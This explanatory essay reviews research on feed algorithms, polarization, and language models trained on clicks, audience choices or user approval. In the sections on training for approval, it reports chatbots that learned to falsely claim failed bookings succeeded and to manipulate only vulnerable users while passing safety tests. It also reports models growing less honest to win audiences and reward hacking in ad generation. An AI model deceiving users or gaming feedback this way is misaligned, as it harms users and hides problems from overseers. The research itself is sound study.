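A recommender could change what people watch without changing what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a website that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total.

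The researchers randomly varied the recommendations. Some participants always got two videos on each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed. The second arrangement imitates a "filter bubble", in which people mostly see views like their own.

One-sided menus raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. The menus hardly changed opinions, and most of the effects on opinion were statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted menu in one of the minimum-wage experiments made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

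The experiments could reliably detect modest shifts, with effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. An effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question in the survey.

A fourth experiment tested rabbit holes more directly by showing some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and others a sequence that stayed at the same level of extremity. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinion. Moderates' opinions did shift depending on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people.

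In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, slanted recommendations made moderates who had started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes earlier. An algorithm that maximized viewing time would therefore have given the first group more slanted recommendations and the second group more balanced ones. Whether engagement favors one-sided content seems to depend on the audience, much as the effect of negative headlines varied between news sites.

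The participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for a laboratory study of persuasion but short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In a longer test during the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw. One of the experiments ran from October to December and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some kept the usual algorithmic feed, while others saw the newest posts first.

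*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), people with that feed on Facebook saw almost half as much uncivil content as the other group, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher.

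Facebook's algorithm was therefore showing people more insults but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have. This is more direct evidence about misleading content than the YouTube studies provide, and it contradicts the claim. But it does not show that engagement ranking is harmless in general, because Facebook had been demoting clickbait and other unwanted posts for years. A feed that ranked posts purely by predicted clicks might have performed worse.

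The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, participation, issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). In a related experiment, researchers cut what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months and detected no change in any of eight measures of political attitudes.

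Critics dispute whether late 2020 was a suitable time for these tests. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so participants with the "usual" feed may have seen less misinformation than normal. If so, the tests would understate the algorithm's harm at other times. The researchers suggested that opinions may be especially hard to change during a bitter campaign, and that three months may be too short. People with chronological feeds could also see posts that their friends had found through algorithmic feeds.

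Meta's involvement raised another concern. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to Princeton SPIA. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the collaboration, said Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous.

### What people click and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one by asking users about individual posts. People tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other side after reading posts from the engagement-based feed than after reading posts from the chronological one.

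This is compatible with the null results from Facebook. A survey taken right after each post measures an immediate reaction, while the Facebook studies measured general attitudes after weeks or months. A person can be briefly irritated by every angry post and still not dislike the other party any more two months later.

The study also compares users' clicks and replies (their revealed preferences) with their stated preferences. Users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement algorithm picked for them. Ranking posts by stated preferences instead reduced anger and hostility towards the other side, but may also have shown people more that they already agreed with.

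A reply to an infuriating post can count as engagement even if the user wishes the post had never appeared. Ranking posts by what users say they want could make a feed more pleasant without making it more accurate, because people can be satisfied with a false post, just as they can with a false headline.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The clearest evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They did this without X's help by paying participants to use their assigned feed, and 4,965 users completed the study.

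Before the experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who did not.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
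| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, while none of the effects of turning it off are. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since the comparison for turning it off has three times as many participants. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policies and current events.

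The algorithm favored posts that attracted likes and comments. It also showed more conservative posts (17.1% of the feed, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed) and far fewer posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

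This could explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect. People who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see much of the same content. The null results from Facebook therefore don't show that its algorithm had never influenced anyone. YouTube's recommender may likewise have helped create the demand for the channels people subscribe to, which casts some doubt on the rabbit-hole definition used by Chen and colleagues, since it treats subscriptions as evidence of independent demand.

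But the people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default. They were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast. These users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control, which could explain why they reacted differently to the algorithm.

A conservative shift on current issues is also not radicalization. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did change affective polarization, using a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in X's feed. Their experiment targeted hostile posts, while switching on X's whole algorithm also brought more entertainment and changed many other things. Hostile posts can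 therefore affect how people feel about the other party, even though X's overall mix of posts had no detectable effect on those feelings in 2023.

It is also unclear whether the political tilt was unplanned. If conservative posts received more engagement, the algorithm could have learned to favor them without anyone at X intending it. Someone could also have adjusted the ranking to favor them. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of such an algorithm depend on the platform owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences explain the tilt only partly, if at all.

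### Demand and slow effects

The shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, offers some support for the view that user demand drives most extreme viewing. According to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, Parler users' overall consumption of conspiratorial content hardly changed because they found it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues used transcripts to measure how extreme real YouTube videos were, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. Such a recommender would be ineffective at radicalizing the general public. If it stopped recommending extreme videos altogether, many of their viewers would probably find them through links or searches.

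Defenders of the radicalization claim can reply that short experiments would miss a slow process. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.002 a week on the 0-to-1 scale that Liu and colleagues used. No existing experiment could detect that after a single session, but the total after a year would be about 0.1, equivalent to 40% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The weekly effects would have to last and add up, and persuasive effects often fade. But a feed repeats its messages, and the experiment on X shows one way brief exposure can have lasting results.

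Feeds may also change what people produce. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe an alt-right channel, The Golden One, whose early videos were mostly about working out and video games and later became more political. If political videos won more viewers, the channel's owner had a reason to make more of them, even if no one at YouTube wanted that. The owner's convictions may also have changed for unrelated reasons.

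Experiments that give different feeds to different users cannot measure how ranking changes the videos creators make, because all the users choose from the same supply. Audits have the same limitation. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* therefore studies supply and demand together, treating extremism as a process in which platforms influence both what people watch and what creators make.

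On present evidence, YouTube's recommender has probably not systematically driven ordinary users to extremism since 2019. Its effect in earlier years, and on the small groups most drawn to extreme content, is harder to judge.

### What data would settle the question

A platform could learn much more by randomly assigning new users to different feeds when they join, before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow. One group would get an engagement-ranked feed, another a chronological feed, and a third a feed ranked by stated preferences. The experiment would have to last at least a year and include phones, which the browsing panels left out. The platform would need to record every recommendation, including those users ignored, and survey users about their beliefs at intervals.

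Experiments need large groups to detect changes in rare outcomes. Suppose 1.0% of users with a chronological feed become regular viewers of extremist channels, and engagement ranking raises this to 1.2%. By the rule of thumb for sizing A/B tests, an experiment would need about 40,000 people per group to detect the difference. Academics would struggle to recruit that many, since Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting far fewer, but it is a small test for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

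To measure the effect on creators, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, so that creators there faced a different audience. The best remaining evidence about YouTube's older algorithm would be the company's own records. If YouTube kept some users on that algorithm for a time in 2019, comparing them with users who got the new one would show how much the old algorithm had contributed to extreme viewing.

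As with the headline archives, someone would also have to check the content for accuracy. If fact-checkers found more false posts in the engagement-ranked feed than in the others, and surveys showed that its users believed more of them, that would be strong evidence that optimizing for engagement misleads people.

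## Experiments that train language models on clicks and audience choices

Feeds and headline tests can only choose among posts and headlines that people have already written. A company can also use its test results to train a language model, which then writes new headlines in the style of the winners. Because this changes the drafts themselves, a writing habit can spread much faster than through testing alone.

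In an experiment with real test results, one course of training raised the share of a language model's drafts containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. By comparison, suppose that 0.7% of a publisher's drafts contain the word, that the publisher tests four drafts per story, and that a draft with the word always wins. Only 2.8% of the winners would contain it, because most tests would not include such a draft. If writers copied the winners, the share would pass 40% after four rounds of testing.

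### How preference fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means giving further training to a model that can already write. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of outputs, one of which did better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works roughly like this:

1. Save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model.
2. Take an article and two headlines that a publisher tested on it, and label them "winner" and "loser".
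3. Calculate how likely the model is to write each headline for that article, and divide by the reference model's probability.
4. Adjust the model so that this ratio rises for the winner compared with the loser.
5. Repeat for thousands of pairs.

In symbols, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(P(winner) / P_ref(winner)) − log(P(loser) / P_ref(loser))])

Here P is the model's probability, P_ref is the reference model's, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model moves from the reference. Suppose training continues until σ equals 0.8. The ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must then be four times what it was in the reference model if β is 1, and about a million times if β is 0.1. Shifts this large are possible because a headline's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so modest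 changes in those probabilities multiply.

The labels come only from clicks, so they don't show whether a headline was accurate or why it won. If "shocking" appears in 60 winning headlines and 40 losing ones, training raises the word's probability more often than it lowers it, and the increase can carry over to articles that contain nothing shocking.

### How "shocking" took over

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, proposed adding explanations to this kind of training. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a later account of the project, compares training with and without them, using 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also increased hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. According to Sudhir, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, and the model overused its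 five most frequent words and dropped many rarer ones.

These figures measure how often certain words appeared, so they don't show how many statements were false. Some articles are shocking, but it is hard to believe that almost half were, so many headlines probably overstated their stories. The team could check this because it collected the articles' text from the web.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It describes a headline generator trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes headlines, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring headlines more likely. One score predicts clicks, and another rewards quality, including faithfulness to the content. When the researchers removed the quality score, the predicted-click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the highest of any version they tried. But a measure of whether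 the content supported the headline fell sharply, to 47.32, and some headlines were clickbait or made up.

Software predicted the clicks in that experiment, so the false headlines may have exploited the software's errors rather than appealed to real readers. But a company that trains on predicted clicks has this problem even if real readers would not have clicked. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications for real users. Its developers held off using reinforcement learning partly because clicks depend so heavily on details such as celebrities' names that a model might start inventing such details.

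### Teaching a model why headlines win

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding a written list of reasons why headlines win to the training. A language model generates possible reasons from small batches of winning and losing headlines. One reason might be that readers respond to a story with a clear protagonist, or to details relevant to them. The researchers then check whether each reason improves the headlines a model generates across all the training data, and a search program picks the best combination. They fine-tune the model as before, but with the selected reasons in its instructions.

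β is meant to limit how far training moves the model, while the list influences the direction. If the instructions already mention a clear protagonist, that feature explains many wins better than the word "shocking" does, so training should increase the use of that word less.

Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines in 38% of comparisons and those from ordinary fine-tuning in 31.5%, and favored neither in the rest. Among comparisons where they had a preference, the split was about 55% to 45%. The new method also reduced clickbait and hyperbole, although nobody had told the model to avoid them. Neither penalizing clickbait directly nor using reasons supplied by human experts improved results on every measure.

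This is a modest but useful improvement in what people say they prefer. The evaluators gave opinions, whereas the training data recorded clicks, so the "shocking" headlines might still get more clicks on a live site. The researchers also tested how the reasons affected the quality of the headlines, which is not the same as honesty. One of their examples of a good reason is the "curiosity gap", which means withholding information so that people click. A model that follows this advice may write more varied headlines that still leave out what readers need to know.

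People can read the list, so an editor could delete the curiosity gap from it before training starts. That is much easier than finding the same tendency among a model's billions of parameters. The list also makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. If it included the finding that readers click when a headline implies a scandal the article doesn't contain, a company that read it and trained on it anyway would be planning to deceive readers.

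### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on an audience's choices makes models less honest outside headline writing. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three tasks:

- writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions
- writing campaign statements from candidates' biographies
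- writing social media posts about news articles

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. The audience was 20 fictional people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each read both messages, wrote some thoughts and chose a favorite.

In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other message. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. A model can learn more from comments than from votes, because comments may show which part of a pitch appealed to people.

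The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles (1,024 of each). Most of the gains were small. The largest was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the choices after training with text feedback. Gains like this appear in the abstract as increases in sales, votes or engagement, but they are percentage points above an even split. A "6.3% increase in sales" means simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

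GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classified each message as harmful or not. The table shows the share of messages classified as harmful, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
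| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
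| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The relative figures make some small changes look large. If each model wrote one pitch per product, the 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. Only three changes in the table are larger than chance would easily produce, according to the same kind of z-test used on Upworthy's two death penalty headlines. All three are in disinformation on social media, which rose for Qwen under both methods and fell for Llama under text feedback. This check is rough because it ignores that all the models wrote about the same items. Accounting for that could make smaller differences detectable.

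The overall pattern is somewhat stronger evidence. Counting each model separately, nine of the ten problem rates rose. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of at least nine rising would be only about 1%. However, the ten results are not fully independent. For example, the populism and disinformation figures came from the same campaign statements.

El and Zou interpret the results as showing that models gain an audience by becoming less honest. Qwen's social media posts fit this interpretation, but its sales pitches do not, because misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning while the trained model won only 50.08% of the choices. Llama's social media posts do not fit it either, because they became both more popular and more accurate. Some figures presented together in the abstract also come from different runs. The 6.3% sales gain is for Llama with rejection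 fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is for Llama with text feedback.

Qwen's sales misrepresentation could have increased by chance or as a side effect of training the model on its own writing, even if customers did not reward false claims. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to test this. If that copy misrepresented products just as often, customers' choices would not have caused the increase.

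### What AI audiences and AI judges can show

One of the sales examples is a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention.

The simulated customers never saw the description, so they could not penalize the false claim about the case's material. They also never received the case and found out what it was made of. In this experiment, any harm from a false claim therefore comes too late to affect the score, just as a refund dispute comes after a hotel has chosen its label. This is realistic for some purchases, but El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

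Simulated people also differ from real ones in what they like. Jung and An combined several AI personas, played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to predict which Upworthy headline had won. The combination was right in 71.0% of 600 pairs, about the same as the 70.2% for a single judgment by Claude Opus 5.5. Adding personas did little to make the AI audience resemble the human one. Jung and An also cite research in which simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting headlines, and simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

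The size of El and Zou's gains is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a real market. If simulated customers are too easily impressed by a silicone case, the experiment overstates how much a model gains by making things up. It could also understate the problem, because real customers can be lonely, frightened or in a hurry. El and Zou got similar results on most measures when they gave the audience demographic profiles instead of biographies, but GPT-4o-mini still simulated every audience member.

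El and Zou compared the AI judge's labels with human labels on 20 examples of each problem. The labels matched on 18 of 20 examples for each of four problems, and on 16 for encouraging unsafe behavior. That agreement is respectable, but 20 examples are too few to confirm rates near 1%. If the judge wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone could account for all of the misrepresentation measured in the untrained Qwen.

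The definition of disinformation is also debatable. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80, when the source article said at least 78. The number is wrong, but most readers would not call it disinformation, which usually implies an intent to deceive. Similarly, "populism" in the table refers to language such as the claim that a "radical progressive left" is assaulting the Constitution. Such language may be inflammatory without misleading anyone about a fact.

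Despite these limits, the experiments show what can happen. El and Zou did not ask for false claims and told the models to stay truthful, yet Qwen's disinformation on social media almost tripled. To find out how often this happens with real people, researchers would have to train models on choices made by human customers, then show those customers the product description and ask whether they would choose differently.

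### Training on users' approval

An earlier experiment produced much more extreme behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their method needs only individual conversations marked good or bad, not pairs, and companies usually receive feedback in this form. The model talked to simulated users, learned from their ratings, and repeated the process several times.

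The researchers chose four settings in which users might reward bad answers:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which users could not see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
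- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The booking case is the clearest example of approval gaming, because users approved of the answer only while they believed something false. The advice setting is less convincing, and Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. They also designed the settings to reward bad behavior, so the results provide little evidence of how common such rewards are.

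The most important finding in "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" is that a chatbot can learn to manipulate only the users who are vulnerable to it. In the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. A headline tester could not target readers this way, because all readers of a given headline see the same words.

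Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary improvement. A guardrail metric that averaged harm over all users would also barely move. To detect the problem, the company would have to examine the vulnerable users separately, which requires knowing who they are.

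Existing safety tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original chatbot on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved some test scores without removing much of the harmful behavior. Using an AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it mainly replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

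Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot trained in the therapy setting write private notes before answering. The notes almost always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user. They are unclear evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answers. The lie about the booking would count as deceptive on the functional account whatever the model's intent, because users believed it and training reinforced it for that reason.

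No real users took part, partly because deploying manipulative chatbots would have raised ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. Larger models also became more harmful, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The risk became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had preferred in tests.

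### Deceptive designs that nobody requested

Language models can also produce deceptive designs without training on a company's test results. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked people to use ChatGPT to design pages for an imaginary shoe shop. Every page the 20 participants made had at least one deceptive design, and the average was five, according to Fast Company Middle East's *ChatGPT was tasked with designing a website*. The pages included fake discounts, invented reviews and warnings that only a few pairs were left.

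The participants had asked for results, such as more newsletter sign-ups, and nobody had asked for deception. ChatGPT warned about a possible problem only once during the study, and 16 of the 20 participants were satisfied with their pages. In a real company, these participants would have been best placed to notice the fake reviews.

*Deception at Scale* compares the designs that models produce with and without a stated goal. Four models generated 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels and shopping carts. With no goal stated, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. This rose to 68.3% when the instructions set business goals such as higher sales. It fell to 46.7% when the instructions asked for designs that were clear and helpful for users, but that drop was not statistically significant.

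The definition was broad. The most common type of problem included using bright red or green buttons to influence people's emotions, which many designers would consider normal. Another was asking for an email address without a privacy policy, although a real site might have put the policy elsewhere on the page. But some designs were plainly obstructive, such as a cancellation screen that offered only to pause the membership. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

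Selection by the shop did not produce the deceptive designs in this experiment, because no customer had seen them and no score had been used to choose them. The models probably learned to make such designs from existing websites, some of which may have been shaped by A/B tests. Selection would then be an indirect cause, but the experiment cannot show where a particular button came from.

However, a team that uses a language model may unknowingly enter these misleading designs in a later A/B test, which could then select them. Across all the instructions, 81.9% of the membership cancellation screens contained a deceptive design. If a team generated four such screens independently, there would be about a 45% chance that all four would be deceptive. The A/B test could then choose only among deceptive designs, even if customers would have preferred an honest one.

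In a follow-up with two of the models, *Deception at Scale* compared several prompts on six types of component. The original prompt produced deceptive designs in 54.2% of cases, compared with 48.6% when the models were told to avoid deception and 38.9% when they were given a list of human values, including informed consent and privacy. Better instructions might therefore help, but the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant, so it is too early to recommend one over another.

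### Training for more than engagement

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, try to control clickbait while the model is writing. For each possible next word, the software combines three scores:

Word's score = log(language model's probability) + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait

One small model estimates how well the headline so far uses a chosen technique, such as arousing curiosity, and another estimates how much it resembles clickbait. An editor can make headlines more cautious by raising λ₂, without retraining the language model.

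The published examples do not always support the method. In one, a neutral headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait control on, the rewrite ended with "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" and omitted the amount. The clickbait model was trained on artificial examples and takes only the headline as input, so it can detect a sensational style but not a false claim in plain language. Aperstein and colleagues leave tests with human judges and real clicks to future work.

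Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles and found that the more engaging ones also tended to be more politically slanted. A model they trained only to make articles more engaging also increased the slant. They then trained another model with a score that combined engagement and low slant, in which the company decides how much weight to give each goal. This model made articles more engaging without significantly increasing the slant, partly by adjusting features such as provocative language.

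The combined score protects only the qualities it measures, so a politically balanced article can still be wrong. The engagement ratings also came from an AI model, with human checks on about 1,000 articles, rather than from clicks. For headlines, the second goal would have to be faithfulness to the article, like the quality score in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*. Predicted clicks were about 11% lower when training included that score.

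## Language models writing ads and headlines in live systems

Several companies now use language models trained on clicks or sales to write text for real customers. Most published accounts come from the companies' own staff, who measure clicks and sales carefully but report much less about whether the text was true.

### Nextdoor's email subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, emails its users posts that might interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post, such as "Good morning neighbors." *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when Nextdoor had ChatGPT write the subject lines instead.

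At first, people clicked less on ChatGPT's text. In one test, the old method had cut a post off after "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", had only 56% of the old version's click-through rate. Zeng and colleagues think it looked like marketing. The old version may also have got more clicks because it broke off before revealing what the petition was for, in which case a simple rule for shortening text had accidentally produced clickbait.

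Nextdoor then used about 50,000 results from its A/B tests to train a reward model, a second model that scored subject lines by how likely they were to get clicks. It correctly predicted which of two subject lines would get more clicks 67% of the time. For each post, Nextdoor sent whichever subject line scored higher, ChatGPT's or the old one.

Subject lines that ChatGPT wrote itself lowered visits to Nextdoor by 6.5%. The drop shrank to 2.8% when the engineers told ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it. When the reward model was also used to choose subject lines, visits rose to 1% above the original level.

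The engineers had asked for extracts partly to stop ChatGPT from inventing things, so in this case a rule that protected accuracy also increased visits. Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a further guardrail against misleading subject lines that look like clickbait, but this is doubtful because they trained it only on clicks. It would reject clickbait only if people didn't click on it.

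### Meta's ad-writing model

In November 2023, Meta gave advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of an ad they have written. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once. Meta's delivery software then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The first model behind the tool imitated examples of good ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks:

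1. The team collected old ads for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and audience. Each text had at least 2,000 showings.
2. They paired the texts and labeled the one with the higher click-through rate the winner, which gave them about 7 million pairs.
3. They trained a reward model to give winners higher scores than losers.
4. They used the reward model's scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

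The fourth step maximizes roughly this quantity:

Reward model's score − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. No part of the formula depends on whether an ad is true.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck limits how well any model could do. With 2,000 showings each and a click-through rate of about 3%, a text that is truly 5% better than its rival would get more clicks only about 61% of the time. A small improvement over guessing can also be enough for training, because it influences every ad the language model writes.

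When AdLlama was trained for too long, its ads became repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward model's scores kept rising, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. To decide which version to use, they checked the candidates with another reward model trained on different data and asked people to compare a small number of ads. People are less likely to notice a fluent false claim about a product they have never seen than to notice that an ad is repetitive.

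Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that imitated good ads. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama than for the others (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). The difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%.

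Some of this gain may have come from the number of ad versions rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions without creating significantly more ads, so Meta's delivery software had more versions of each ad to choose from. That could raise clicks even if AdLlama's text were no better on average than the older model's.

Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy, complaints, refunds, or how often advertisers corrected the suggestions. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which they did not use because purchase data are sparser and noisier. They also had reason to worry about invented details. AdLlama started from the older model, which was trained partly on ads rewritten by another language model, and those ads contained more made-up content than the human-written examples.

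The main protection is that advertisers must select each text before it runs. A bookstore owner would probably notice if the tool offered customers a discount that didn't exist. This check is better than a newsroom's when software picks among model-written headlines, because the advertiser knows the product and may have to deal with angry customers. But the check does little to stop advertisers who want to deceive people. For example, Meta's tools suggested new wording for a Reuters reporter's implausible investment ad.

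### Product titles at Alibaba and search ads at Baidu

Two Chinese companies have automated more of the work. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes product titles for ads on Alibaba's shopping platform. *RELATE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes ads for Baidu's search engine. The table compares both systems with Meta's.

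| Company | What training rewards | Reported gain per showing | Compared with | Protection against false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Predicted clicks | 6.7% more clicks | A model that imitated good ads | Advertisers select each text |
| Alibaba | Clicks in live tests | 1.11% more clicks, 1.02% more revenue | Human-written titles | An instruction not to invent details |
| Baidu | Predicted conversions, quality and variety | 9.19% more conversions | An earlier model | Scores for correctness and for avoiding misleading claims |

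A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The three gains are not directly comparable because each company used a different baseline, and human-written titles are harder to beat than a weak model.

Alibaba's system wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products. The platform tested them against the human-written titles for two weeks, and the engineers trained the model on 500,000 pairs in which its own title had won. To reduce the effect of luck, they showed the same titles to a second group of shoppers under identical conditions, and gave a pair only half weight in training unless the same title won in both groups.

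The prompt instructed the model not to invent prices, promotions or endorsements, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often it followed this instruction. In one of their examples, the human-written title for a heated knee massager described it as warming and therapeutic. The trained model's title began "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a happy customer, and ended with "Bonus Herbal Pads Included". The pads may have been in the product information, which the example leaves out.

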